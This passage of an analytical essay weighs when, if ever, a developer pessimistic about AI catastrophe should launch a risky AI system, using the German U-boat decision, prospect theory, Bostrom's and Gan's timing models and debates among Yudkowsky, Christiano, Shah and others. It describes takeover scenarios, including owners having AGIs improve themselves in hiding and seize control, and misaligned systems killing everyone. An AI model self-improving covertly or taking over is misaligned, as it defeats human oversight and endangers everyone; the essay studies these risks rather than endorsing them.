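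The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had long resisted the plan as an all-or-nothing bet with Germany's existence as the stake. He asked the naval leaders what position the country would be in if they were wrong. They asked in return what position he expected to be in by autumn if exhaustion forced Germany to beg for peace without having made proper use of its submarines. They dismissed his question about how bad failure would be on the grounds that the alternative was hopeless.

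The military understood the danger. Summarizing a meeting the day before the decision, Hindenburg wrote: "We count upon war with America." The United States declared war that April. In the spring of 1918, Ludendorff gambled again with a series of offensives in France before American troops could arrive in full strength. The offensives failed, and by November Germany had lost the war and the Kaiser had been overthrown in the revolution his government had feared.

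The quotations fit the theory well, but Goemans and Fey chose a case they expected to fit, and they acknowledge that one example cannot replace a systematic test. The documents are also consistent with ordinary miscalculation. The navy had promised that it could weaken Britain enough to force it to negotiate before America's strength counted. Some of those present may have believed this, and leaders who overestimate a weapon will use it whether or not there is a floor on their losses.

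### The pull of a certain loss

People can also take bad gambles when they would bear the whole loss themselves. For their 1979 paper *Prospect Theory*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked 95 people to choose between a certain loss of 3,000 and an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000, in hypothetical money. The gamble loses more on average (3,200), yet 92 percent chose it. When the same amounts were gains, 80 percent preferred the certain 3,000.

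In their explanation, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, often what they have now, and each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before. Losing 4,000 feels less than a third worse than losing 3,000, so a chance of losing nothing can seem worth the extra risk. The participants had no insurer or limited liability to shield them from losses. Goemans and Fey deliberately leave such psychology out of their model, in which leaders gamble only because of how they keep or lose office. In practice the two causes are hard to separate, since a leader about to lose a war faces a painful loss and may also have little left to lose.

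Someone who believes an AI catastrophe is inevitable also faces something like a choice between a certain loss and a long shot. The psychology of such choices would then favor launching even when waiting has the higher expected value. Ten more years of life are a real benefit of waiting, but they may feel trivial to someone who already assumes everything after them is lost. Choices about hypothetical sums of money are weak evidence of how anyone would decide about extinction, so this is only a reason for suspicion.

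### A floor that is only a belief

The law limits how much a failing bank's owners can lose. They can know exactly what the bank is worth and how likely the venture is to fail, and still want to go ahead, because someone else pays. An AI pessimist has no such protection, because a failed launch would kill the pessimist along with everyone else. But if catastrophe really is certain and would come just as soon without the launch, a failed launch leaves nobody worse off. Unlike the banker, then, a pessimist who has judged the situation correctly can defend the gamble as good for everyone.

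So it would be unfair to accuse the pessimist of having the banker's motive. But the pessimist's floor depends on an estimate of default risk, which could be wrong. If the default risk is really 50 percent, the 5 percent plan cuts everyone's chance of survival from 50 percent to 5 percent, and a pessimist who was certain of catastrophe would have counted none of that loss.

The closest banking equivalent is an owner who underestimates the bank's assets. If the assets are worth 120 but the owner believes they are worth 90 and takes the gamble in the table, the owner gives up a stake worth 20 for one with an expected value of 5, and the insurer's expected loss rises from zero to 54. Their combined expected loss is 69, compared with 39 when the owner knowingly gambles with an insolvent bank, because the solvent bank has more to lose. An auditor could prevent this mistake by valuing the loans,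 but nobody can audit the default risk of AI in the same way.

Germany's leaders fall somewhere between the banker and the pessimist. Much of the loss they discounted fell on other people, since a peace that ended their rule would have left most Germans alive and many with more political rights. But their floor was also partly a belief, which was too gloomy in at least one respect. Revolution broke out in Russia two months after the submarine decision, and Russia left the war in March 1918. Germany fought on until that November, even with the United States against it, though the case for the submarines had assumed that Germany could not hope to succeed after 1917. Nobody knows whether waiting would have brought a better peace, but Germany's position without the gamble was probably less desperate than its leaders thought.

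Because the floors differ, different measures might prevent a bad gamble in each case. Regulators can require a bank's owners to keep more of their own money in it, so that they have something to lose. Since 1991, US law has also directed regulators to step in before a weak bank runs up losses for the insurer. Raising the personal stakes would not restrain the pessimist, who already expects to die if the launch fails. Only a lower estimate of the default risk, or someone else with the power to refuse the launch, would do that.

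Some AI developers could have both kinds of floor. If a launch went wrong and killed a million people, lawsuits might bankrupt the company, but its shareholders would lose no more than they had invested. A company that was running out of money or far behind its rivals would be in much the same position as the bank with assets of 90. A pessimist in charge of it would have both an honest and a selfish reason to launch, and might not know which had persuaded them more.

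## When waiting keeps the choice open

The break-even chance compares launching now with never launching. Developers rarely face that choice, because a team that holds back this year can usually still launch next year, perhaps with a safer system. Nobody can undo a launch. Someone who is sure catastrophe is coming may therefore think the gamble is better than never launching and still have good reason to wait.

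### Yearly risk and total risk

Let *s* be the launch's chance of success today, *s′* its chance of success in a year, and *h* the risk of a catastrophe during that year. A postponed launch saves the world only if the world gets through the year and the launch then succeeds, so waiting is better when

(1 − *h*) × *s′* > *s*

Suppose another year of research would raise the chance of success from 5 percent to 7 percent. If *h* is 20 percent, waiting gives a 5.6 percent chance of success (0.80 × 7 percent), so the team should wait. If *h* is 40 percent, waiting gives only a 4.2 percent chance, so the team should launch. The two options have the same chance of success when *h* is just under 29 percent.

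This rule does not include the default risk. A default risk of 99 percent could come from a few terrible years or from decades of moderately dangerous ones, and the difference can determine whether it is better to wait or deploy. The table shows the same 99 percent spread evenly over periods of four different lengths.

| Period over which the 99% risk builds up | Risk in each year | Chance of success after waiting a year | Better choice |
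|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 60% | 2.8% | launch now |
| 10 years | 37% | 4.4% | launch now |
| 20 years | 21% | 5.6% | wait |
| 50 years | 9% | 6.4% | wait |

All four rows describe people who think the 5 percent plan is five times as good as never launching, but only those who expect the risk to build up within about 14 years should launch today.

The risk would probably vary over time. If it comes mainly from rivals, it may be low until they catch up and then rise sharply. If rivals would catch up within two years, as Yudkowsky guesses, the leader might be fairly safe for some months, and it would do better to launch shortly before its lead ran out than at once. But the leader may not know how long its lead is, and Alexander's point that others are probably close behind suggests that the lead may be short.

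A year of research can add more when the odds are worse to begin with. If research cuts the risk of failure by a tenth, from 95 percent to 85.5, the chance of success nearly triples, from 5 percent to 14.5. Waiting is then better unless the risk during the year is above 65 percent. For a system that already has a 90 percent chance of success, the same proportional cut raises that chance only to 91 percent, and waiting is better only if the risk during the year is below about 1 percent. So the case for postponing a launch is strongest when the launch is unlikely to succeed, provided that research makes some progress. If research cuts the risk of failure by only a hundredth, a 5 percent chance of success rises to 5.95 percent, and waiting is better only if the risk during the year is below 16 percent.

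The rule leaves out two things that may happen during the year. Governments might agree on a treaty that removes the danger, which is a further reason to wait. But the team might also lose the ability to launch, for example if a government seizes the system or a rival disables it. If the chance of this is one in four, the 5.6 percent in the first example falls to 4.2, and the team should launch now unless it expects substantial outside help.

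### When to stop waiting

A team that applies the rule every year should keep waiting as long as the chance of success grows by a larger percentage each year than the world's chance of surviving until the launch falls. The best time to launch is when the first rate has dropped to equal the second. Bostrom credits this condition to a simple model that Damon Binder published on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2021. In that model, the first rate is how fast safety improves and the second is the background risk of catastrophe.

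If the risk of a failed launch falls at a steady rate *r* and the background risk is *h* a year, the condition implies that the team should launch once the risk of failure has fallen to *h*/(*h* + *r*). If *r* is 10 percent, the team should wait until the risk of failure is about 9 percent when *h* is 1 percent, but only until it is about 67 percent when *h* is 20 percent. A high background risk can therefore justify a very dangerous launch, but a team whose system has a 95 percent risk of failure should wait in both cases.

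Early work on this question assumed a much lower background risk. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) distinguished risks that accumulate over time, such as asteroid strikes, from the one-time risk of creating superintelligence. McAleese guessed that superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower that risk by about one percentage point. Natural disasters add only about 0.0001 percentage points a year, so if they were the only other danger, the case for delay would be overwhelming. Human-made dangers such as synthetic biology weaken that case. In the gamble, the main danger of waiting is somebody else's AI, so *h* could be many thousands of times higher than the natural risk.

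A rule that allows one more year of waiting may lead to endless postponement. Bostrom notes that people who dread an imminent danger far more than a distant one may decide "not today" each time the launch date arrives. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, except where a single actor or an international body controlled the timing.

### Bostrom's patient

Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient. The default outcome in his comparison is even more certain than the one an AI pessimist expects, because everyone now alive will eventually die. But with 40 years left on average, people face about a 2.5 percent risk of dying each year, so his model often favors waiting.

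His comparison of launching now with never launching is a special case of a more general formula. Let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of death before superintelligence and *m*₁ the yearly risk after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of life before and after. Launching at once is better than never launching if the risk of annihilation is below

1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀)

With *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400, doubling the quality of life after a successful launch raises the limit from 97.1 percent to 98.6 percent.

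Bostrom then lets people choose the date. The risk of a failed launch starts at *p*₀ and falls at a steady rate *r* as safety research advances, while people go on dying of ordinary causes. The delay that gives existing people the most expected years of life is

(1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. In other words, people should wait until the risk of failure has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*) and then launch. If research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, that level is about 19 percent. The table gives some of the resulting delays.

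| Yearly cut in the risk of failure | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 95% | Initial risk 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | never launch |
| 0.1% | launch now | launch now | 16.9 years | 58.1 years |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | 31.4 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years | 4.9 years |
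| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper prints 14.3 years for an initial risk of 95 percent and a yearly cut of 1 percent. A reader on LessWrong noticed the mistake, and the formula does give 31.4.)

In the column for 95 percent, the best delay first grows and then shrinks as research gets faster. If research is very slow, people die during the wait while the system gets barely any safer. A long wait is also unnecessary when research is very fast, because the system soon becomes safe enough. It is best never to launch in only one case, where the risk is 99 percent and never falls. A 1 percent chance of 1,400 years of life is worth 14 years on average, less than the 40 that people already have.

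The same formula can describe an AI pessimist if we raise the yearly risk before launch. Suppose that, on top of ordinary mortality, there is a 99 percent risk of an AI catastrophe spread evenly over twenty years. If a system has a 95 percent risk of failure and research cuts this by 10 percent a year, the added risk shortens the best delay from 15.5 years to just under three. The world would then have about a 52 percent chance of lasting until the launch, which would have a 29 percent chance of success. Even for someone nearly certain of catastrophe, waiting therefore gives an overall chance of success of about 15 percent, three times that of launching immediately.

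This result depends mostly on the rate of progress, and nobody knows what that rate would be. Bostrom expects research to go fastest just after the developers have a system that is ready to deploy, because they can then study the system itself and use it to help with the research. In one of his scenarios, the risk of failure falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first three or four months, 25 percent a year for the year after that, then 5 percent and eventually 2 percent. The best pause is 1.3 years if the initial risk is 50 percent and 6.3 years if it is 95 percent. These rates are only illustrative. But if anything like this pattern is right, developers who deployed as soon as they had a system would miss the months in which waiting reduces the risk fastest.

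Waiting also gives the developers time to test the system. In another of Bostrom's models, they do not know at first how dangerous their system is, and they run a new test each time research cuts the risk by another fifth. The best plan is to launch after good results and keep working after bad ones. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 percent to 20.6 percent. Testing is worth less to an extreme pessimist, because a bad result is less likely to change the decision. If the default risk is 99 percent, a test that cuts the launch's chance of success from 5 percent to 2 percent still leaves it above the break-even chance. If the default risk is 96 percent, the developers would call off the launch after the same result.

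### Objections to Bostrom's model

Bostrom does not recommend a policy. He counts only people alive today, and he acknowledges that nobody can simply choose the date of superintelligence. For example, an attempted pause might push development into secret projects or to less cooperative developers, or let computing power accumulate so that progress is explosive when the pause ends.

These qualifications do not satisfy Haggstrom, who calls the restriction to existing people a kind of "deniability clause" that allows Bostrom to disown conclusions he has chosen to publish. He also objects that the calculation values years of good life and mostly leaves out what people want. He suspects most people would refuse even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He criticizes Bostrom for never mentioning consent and fears policymakers will take the paper literally.

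In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Jan Kulveit made a similar point about the surgery analogy. A real patient's wishes matter, he said, but Bostrom's calculation seems to leave the decision to a planner. Bostrom replied that people can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. He described the focus on existing people as one part of a more plausible view, and said it would be highly misleading to read the model as showing that a 97 percent risk is acceptable, because it shows only that life expectancy would rise. He had picked the 1,400-year figure somewhat arbitrarily. He also thought the same perspective would favor a much slower and more cautious pace if people could become safe both individually and collectively.

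That defense is fair, but the exercise leaves out concern for future generations, and its results are sensitive to that concern. One reader reworked the model for people willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy to make it more likely that future generations will exist. With an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the delay grew from 8 months to 11 years, and people could still expect to live about 1,000 years.

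In Bostrom's model, future people should want a delay, because ordinary deaths do not end humanity. In the gamble, however, a default AI catastrophe would also prevent future people from existing, so they need the launch date with the best overall chance of survival. The one-year rule is already meant to find that date.

### Learning first or pausing later

So far, the team has had a finished system and has needed to decide when to launch it. Developers can also pause earlier, while they are still building the system. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies when a pause for safety research does the most good. Its numerical example uses judgments from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. In this example, developers moving at full speed take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human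 experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, with a 75 percent chance of permanently losing control of AI along the way.

In this example, total risk is again a poor guide to how dangerous it is to wait. Three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. A year's pause at the beginning would add only about a 2 percent risk while it lasted, because the systems at that stage are not yet very dangerous.

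Gan measures danger as a hazard, a rate of risk that adds up over time. A month's pause reduces the overall risk when

*m* × *A* > *w*

Here *m* is the rate at which a month of safety research reduces all later hazards, *A* is the total hazard ahead, and *w* is the hazard of pausing for a month. At the start of the example, *m* is 0.086, *A* is 1.386 (equivalent to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe) and *w* is 0.002, so a month's pause removes about fifty times as much hazard as it adds. By around month 16 a pause adds more hazard than it removes, because the current system has become dangerous to have around and little of the danger lies ahead for research to reduce.

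Even when a pause is worthwhile, a laboratory may do better to develop stronger systems first. Those systems might make safety research more productive, and lessons from weaker ones might not carry over to them. But the laboratory has less protection while it waits. A later pause is better only if the extra protection afterward outweighs the protection lost by waiting plus any increase in the danger of the pause itself.

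Gan applies this test to a 12-month pause that moves computing power from capability research to safety research. If productivity stays constant and all the knowledge carries over, the laboratory should pause immediately, which cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent to 15 percent. Pausing immediately is still best if productivity triples as the systems improve. If half the knowledge also becomes useless, the best time to start the pause is month 9, but the final risk is then 27 percent, only slightly lower than the 30 percent from an immediate pause. In this example, developers therefore gain little by delaying the pause in the hope of better research later.

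The case for all these pauses depends on researchers learning something useful. If they learn nothing, slowing down can increase the risk, because the laboratory spends longer with each dangerous system. In one of Gan's cases, limits on capability research extend the 18 months to 30 and raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Someone who expects nothing from alignment research would have no reason to wait for it, but might still wait for a treaty.

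A pause must also fit within the laboratory's lead. Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both to keep the risk of catastrophe below about 5 percent a month and to delay no stage of development by more than 12 months, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the example assumes, no policy can keep both promises. At half the assumed productivity, for instance, the laboratory would need at least 34 months to learn enough, and it has only 30. An agreement with the rival that added five months to the lead would remove that particular obstacle, even if the research did not improve. Pessimists who think alignment is slow rather than hopeless therefore have a strong reason to seek more time from rivals before considering a launch.

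## Whether pessimism about alignment counts against one's own system

The break-even rule compares the plan's chance of success with the chance of surviving without it, and the examples so far have varied one while holding the other fixed. In practice, both depend on how hard alignment is. If it is so hard that rivals' systems will almost certainly kill everyone, the developers' own system probably will too, whereas a fair chance that their own system does what they intend suggests that rivals' systems may also have a fair chance of doing what rivals intend.

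The technical reasons for despair in "AGI Ruin" apply no matter who builds the system. Human raters make the same predictable mistakes whichever developer employs them, and a developer's good intentions do not make a system adopt its training score as a goal. Developers who expect rivals to fail for these reasons should expect to fail too. If they have overestimated the difficulty of alignment, they have probably underestimated both their own plan's chance of success and the world's chance of surviving without it. These are *correlated errors*, which tend to occur together because the estimates share a premise, a method or a source.

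### A hard world and an easier one

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 90 percent chance that alignment is extremely hard and a 10 percent chance that it is much easier.

| | Probability | Chance of survival if the team waits | Chance of success if it launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard world | 90% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Easier world | 10% | 80% | 60% |
| Average | | 8.9% | 6.45% |

Waiting gives an 8.9 percent chance of a safe outcome (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 80), while launching gives 6.45 percent (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 60). The team should wait, even though the researcher puts the default risk at 91 percent.

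The researcher could easily make the mistake of judging the default and her plan under different assumptions. She puts the chance of survival by default at 1 percent because she pictures the hard world she believes in. For her plan, she pictures the ways it could work, most of which involve alignment being easier than she expected, and she arrives at 6.45 percent. She then wrongly concludes that a launch would make survival six times as likely.

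The 6.45 percent includes the possibility that she is wrong about alignment, but the 1 percent does not. The valid comparisons are 0.5 with 1, 60 with 80, and 6.45 with 8.9, and waiting is better in all three. Her mistake led her to an option that is worse in both worlds, so no level of confidence in the hard world could justify it.

The break-even rule uses averages, so it holds however closely the two estimates move together. The connection matters when people revise their estimates. Suppose a new training method does well in tests, and the researcher's confidence in the hard world falls from 90 percent to 50. The plan's chance of success rises from 6.45 percent to about 30, and the team may feel ready to launch. But the chance of surviving without a launch also rises, from 8.9 percent to about 40, because rivals can use the method too. A good test result strengthens the case for launching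 only to the extent that it reveals something specific to the team's own system.

In this example the easier world supplies 6 of the plan's 6.45 points and 8 of the 8.9 points for waiting, so the decision depends mostly on what would happen if the pessimist were wrong. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a related point in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to "AGI Ruin". His research concentrates on cases where almost everything goes badly, but he thinks much of the chance of survival may lie in easier worlds. He also thinks nobody yet knows how hard alignment is, because society has put so little effort into it. He considers MIRI's failure to solve some of the problems weak evidence of their difficulty, since MIRI would probably also fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve.

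However, Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people should not pick one convenient reason alignment might be easy and act as if it were true. Even if alignment turns out to be easy, it will probably be for a different reason than the one they picked, so a team that bases its launch on such a guess could still fail.

A pessimist can still make a consistent case for launching if the plan does better than the default in the hard world. Suppose launching raises the chance of success there by 2 points, to 3 percent, but lowers it by 20 points in the easier world. Launching is then the better choice if the researcher is more than about 91 percent sure of being in the hard world (20/22). At 90 percent, waiting is still slightly better. The team would need some reason to think that its system could succeed in conditions where everyone else's would almost certainly fail.

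### When the danger is other developers

Pessimism about coordination can lower the estimated chance of survival without a launch while leaving the plan's chance of success unchanged. Suppose alignment is feasible for a careful developer, but its rivals are reckless and no government will restrain them. The chance of survival might be 2 percent without a launch and 30 percent with one, so launching would make survival fifteen times as likely. These estimates are consistent because the 2 percent figure reflects how the rivals behave. If it instead reflected the difficulty of alignment, that difficulty would also reduce the plan's chance of success.

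*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes an extreme version of this view. It assumes that alignment is solved and that a growing number of people own AGIs that follow their orders. Each owner could have an AGI improve itself in hiding and then take over, and the first to do so would probably win. The owners face something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking, whatever the others do, although all would prefer peace. One possible way out is for a few owners with similar values to carry out a pivotal act together. Someone who fears this future has no particular reason to distrust their own AGI.

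Coordination pessimists can make a different mistake about correlation, which is to conclude that catastrophe is nearly certain just because many developers are reckless. Suppose ten rivals each launch a system that has a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. If the risks are independent, the world's chance of surviving all ten launches is (2/3)¹⁰, or a little under 2 percent. But if all ten use the same method, and the one-in-three risk is the chance that the method doesn't work, then either every system is safe or none is, and the world has a 67 percent chance of surviving. Real rivals would share some methods and some blind spots, so the chance of survival is probably somewhere in between.

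Many pessimists partly hold both views. The example is more realistic if the researcher splits her easier world into cases based on how rivals behave.

| World | Chance of survival if the team waits | Chance of success if it launches |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment very hard | 1% | 0.5% |
| Alignment easier, other developers fairly careful | 80% | 60% |
| Alignment easier, other developers reckless | 2% | 30% |

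If she keeps 90 percent probability on the world where alignment is very hard, launching becomes the better choice once slightly more than half of the remaining 10 percent goes to the world with reckless rivals. So even someone who is mainly pessimistic about alignment has to decide largely on whether other developers would still get everyone killed if alignment proved manageable.

### Whether a careful developer would have time

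The 30 percent figure assumes that the careful team can do its work properly while the others race. Daniel Kokotajlo, a coordination pessimist who leads the AI Futures Project, gives some reason to doubt this. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), he thinks that alignment is probably solvable with enough time but that the world is not on course to have that time. That shortage of time is a good reason to expect a high default risk, but the careful team faces it too, so it is not a good reason to expect a launch now to succeed.

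According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race would leave the world less time to work on alignment, draw time and resources away from safety research, and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on that research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that the likely winner would also face greater risks, since racing means giving up some safety for speed. They acknowledge that slower AI development could slow alignment research, which may depend on having powerful systems.

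In the coordination example, the plan would remain better than never launching unless racing pressure cut its chance of success from 30 percent to below 2 percent. But a careful team also has to finish in time. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a fictional dialogue about computer security, an expert estimates that a careful team building a new kind of system would need at least 50 percent more time or two more years, whichever is less, than a careless team with the same people and tools. She calls this a very optimistic minimum. If careless rivals needed 18 months, the careful team would need at least 27, so it would have to start at least nine months earlier to finish at the same time.

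If the team has a method that works, it could also give the method away. Rivals do not want to die either, and if they adopted it, the chance of surviving without a launch would rise. The expert in the dialogue explains that this might fail because rivals determined to win could skip the slow, careful parts of the method and go even faster. So the 2 percent figure assumes that rivals would stay reckless even if someone gave them a way to be safe. That may be true of some companies and governments, but it is a strong assumption to make about all the ones that matter.

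Kokotajlo's remedy is to change how the rivals behave, which is the cause of coordination pessimism. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that his group recommends that the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown", with several companies in several countries developing superintelligence slowly and openly. A launch makes sense only to someone who believes that such an agreement cannot be reached and that the developers can still align their system in the time they have.

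### A limited task

An alignment pessimist could reply that the developers need their system to be safe for only one job, whereas rivals will sell theirs for open-ended use. If aligning a system for that job is easier than aligning one for everything a rival's customers might want, the plan could have a 3 percent chance of success where the default has a 1 percent chance.

Yudkowsky made a version of this point in a 2021 dialogue with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo suggested that the pivotal task could be alignment research. Yudkowsky thought that would be more dangerous than designing microscopic machines, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He wanted the "least dangerous, most easily aligned" task that would still be powerful enough. He expected the first workable solution, if there ever was one, to be 98 percent keeping the AI from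 thinking about dangerous topics it didn't need. The other 2 percent would be getting it to think about one dangerous topic without devising a strategy that kills everyone.

He did not believe that giving an AI a narrow job would make its abilities narrow. He gave the example of a system that drives red cars. Its designers may persuade it to refuse to drive blue ones, but they cannot make it unable to drive them while it can drive red ones well, because the two skills are almost the same. Similarly, a system that can design machines to destroy every GPU can also design machines to do other things. Its developers have to rely on its motives to keep it to the assigned task, so they still have to align it.

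His claim that there are no weak pivotal acts limits how easy the task can be. It rests on his view that the AI would have to do things that people cannot work out for themselves, and therefore cannot fully check. MIRI's later revision of "AGI Ruin" uses the term pivotal "uses" instead of "acts" but keeps the claim. It compares such an AI to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while its design actively prevents a meltdown. On this view, choosing a limited task can make alignment less difficult, but any task big enough to matter still needs a system that would kill everyone if its goals were wrong, so the reasons for expecting alignment to be hard apply to that system too.

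The claim that no weak pivotal act exists is very strong, and it rests partly on the fact that people have looked for one and found nothing. Several researchers reject the reasoning behind it. In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), the alignment researcher Rohin Shah argued that many safety measures fall short of solving alignment but raise the level of intelligence at which a failure becomes fatal. For example, developers could build a system that states plans but never carries them out. To succeed, a bad plan would then have to be so complicated that the people executing it didn't notice where it led. Shah thought there was a real chance that such measures would keep working up to the level of intelligence a pivotal act requires.

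Yudkowsky replied that if the stated plans are powerful enough to save the world, it hardly helps that humans carry them out. He said that asking for a safely weak system to do such strong work was like asking for "nonwet water". In his conversation with Ngo, he allowed for an exception in which aliens promise an aligned superintelligence in return for a computer-checkable proof of a single theorem somewhat beyond human reach. An AI might find that proof by combining a huge number of fairly shallow patterns, without the kind of thinking he considers dangerous. He did not think alignment research was much like this.

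The two sides therefore agree that some difficult intellectual work is safe, but disagree about where it stops being safe. Shah expects AI systems to get gradually better at planning, so that they become useful well before they are lethal. He thinks Yudkowsky expects a sharper change between systems that rely on many shallow rules of thumb and systems that really plan. Christiano also expects gradual improvement, with AI speeding up alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. He thinks people will be able to check much of that research, because checking a solution is much easier than producing one in almost every field. He considers the idea of a pivotal act misguided, since aligned systems can reduce the danger through better research and convincing demonstrations of the risk, without a single decisive step.

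Neither answer supports an alignment pessimist's case for launching. If Yudkowsky is right, the job requires a dangerous system, and the developers will probably fail to align it. If Shah and Christiano are right, weaker systems can do much of the work, reducing the need for a powerful one that nobody can verify. Other developers and governments could also use those weaker systems, which raises the chance of surviving without a launch. The case for the gamble is strongest if the team needs only a moderately powerful system that it has almost learned to control while its rivals recklessly pursue something far worse, which is mainly a coordination problem.

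Critch accepts that there is no weak pivotal act and treats this as a reason for no single group to attempt one. In his example of a shared alternative, states and companies each do part of the work of making the internet far more secure and installing devices that can disable hardware running rogue AI. Yudkowsky answered in the comments that this would require monitoring every computer in the world, and asked what would happen to countries that refused. He said a plan can sound less frightening just because it leaves such details vague. The example would indeed take a great deal of force if some governments resisted. But a group of governments already has powers that no AI company has, so it would need less help from an unverified AI.

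By 2026 the AI Futures Project had developed a version of Ngo's suggestion into a detailed proposal called Plan A. Under it, the United States and China would pause AI development for some years once AIs were about as capable as the most brilliant humans, keep those AIs in heavily guarded data centers, and have them work on alignment. Nate Soares, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), doubts that this would work as written. He expects people working with AIs on alignment to settle on wrong answers and press ahead, and he would prefer to shut down AI development completely. Unlike the researcher in the two-world example, Soares applies his pessimism about alignment consistently. He counts it against a slow, internationally supervised plan, and it would count even more heavily against a hurried launch by one company.

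### Why middling chances should be rare

Yudkowsky has remarked that a project able to avoid near-certain death could probably get the risk below 5 percent with slightly more effort. If he is right, few teams will ever have a system with a 5 percent or 30 percent chance of success. Most will have almost no chance, and the rest will have a very good one.

The expert in the security dialogue explains this pattern by saying that improvements often multiply a project's odds instead of adding percentage points to its chances. If the odds are a million to one against, good advice might make success five times as likely, but that still leaves odds of 200,000 to one against, a chance that rounds to zero. The same fivefold improvement in odds would take a project from a 15 percent chance of success to 47 percent. A project that starts at a million to one against must improve its odds a millionfold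 to reach even chances, but then needs only a further nineteenfold improvement to bring the risk of failure down to 5 percent.

The pattern depends on a project's initial chance of success. A team that starts at 1 percent must improve its odds 99-fold to reach an even chance, then by the same factor of nineteen to reach 95 percent. The second step is no longer small compared with the first, and middling chances are not unusual. So the remark makes most sense for someone who thinks the chance of solving alignment is far below 1 percent. That person should also think a launch with present methods has close to zero chance of success, and so see very little to gain from the gamble.

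A developer could still reasonably estimate a 30 percent chance of success, for example because she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that her team's method works. But then the system she has built is already either fairly safe or nearly hopeless, and further study might reveal which.

Yudkowsky's remark also weakens the case for taking even odds when they are available. Suppose a team has a 50 percent chance of success, and "slightly more effort" means one more year of work, which would raise the chance to 95 percent. By the one-year rule, waiting is better unless the risk of catastrophe during that year is above 47 percent. If Yudkowsky is right about how little work would remain at that point, doing the work first would usually be better.

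### Whether a careful team can beat the average

The developers might also claim to be better at alignment than their rivals, and this could justify launching. If unusual care multiplies the plan's odds of success by five in each of the first example's two worlds, its chance of success rises from 0.5 percent to about 2.5 percent in the hard world and from 60 percent to 88 percent in the easier one. The average is then 11 percent, compared with 8.9 percent for waiting, so the team should launch unless it expects to do better by launching later.

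But the team has to know it is that careful. In the dialogue, an investor defends the head of a drone company, who has given almost no thought to security, by saying he worries that someone else will get to market first and misuse the technology. The expert replies that this is "utterly different" from worrying about how one's own system might behave in unexpected conditions, and far more common. She adds that people who lack the second kind of caution have trouble recognizing it in others, so they struggle to hire someone who has it. A coordination pessimist at the head of an AI company may be in the same position as the drone maker, because fear of reckless rivals can feel like caution without making the company's own system any safer.

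By late 2026, developers could test how their models behaved and monitor much of their written reasoning, but they could not prove that a model was aligned or establish what it would do once it could overpower them. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander described the alignment techniques of the time as ones that "mostly-sort-of-work" and treated provably aligned AI as a best-case hope for the future. A team that claims a fivefold advantage over its rivals is therefore relying largely on its opinion of its own methods. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that even people who are trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe.

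## How reliable estimates of near-certain catastrophe are

The researchers in these examples all start from a very high default risk, where a difference of a few percentage points can change whether a launch looks worthwhile. To make that judgment, a pessimist has to know that the default risk is 99 percent rather than 90, not just have good reason to fear a catastrophe, and informed people's estimates differ by far more than those nine points.

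### How far the estimates differ

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the p(doom) figures of well-known people in the field. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is at 99.9 percent, Yudkowsky is above 95 percent, Christiano is at 46 percent, and Yann LeCun, who helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI, is below 0.01 percent. If these figures were treated as default risks, the break-even chance would range from 0.1 percent to more than 99.99 percent. But some people on the list use "doom" to mean extinction, while others also include a permanent loss of human control.

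Well-known researchers' estimates are a poor guide to what researchers in general think. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 1,321 estimated how likely it was that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question did not specify a time frame. The median answer was 5 percent, and a minority with much higher estimates pulled the mean up to 16.2 percent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent, so only about one researcher in twenty gave an estimate above 70 percent. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organizers assigned questions at random, so this group should resemble the survey's other respondents.

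More than two years later, people attending a public event at Harvard answered a version of the same question, and their answer was about ten times as high. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) puts their median before the event between 40 and 60 percent. The comparison is only rough because they had chosen to attend and their version of the question added the word "unimpeded".

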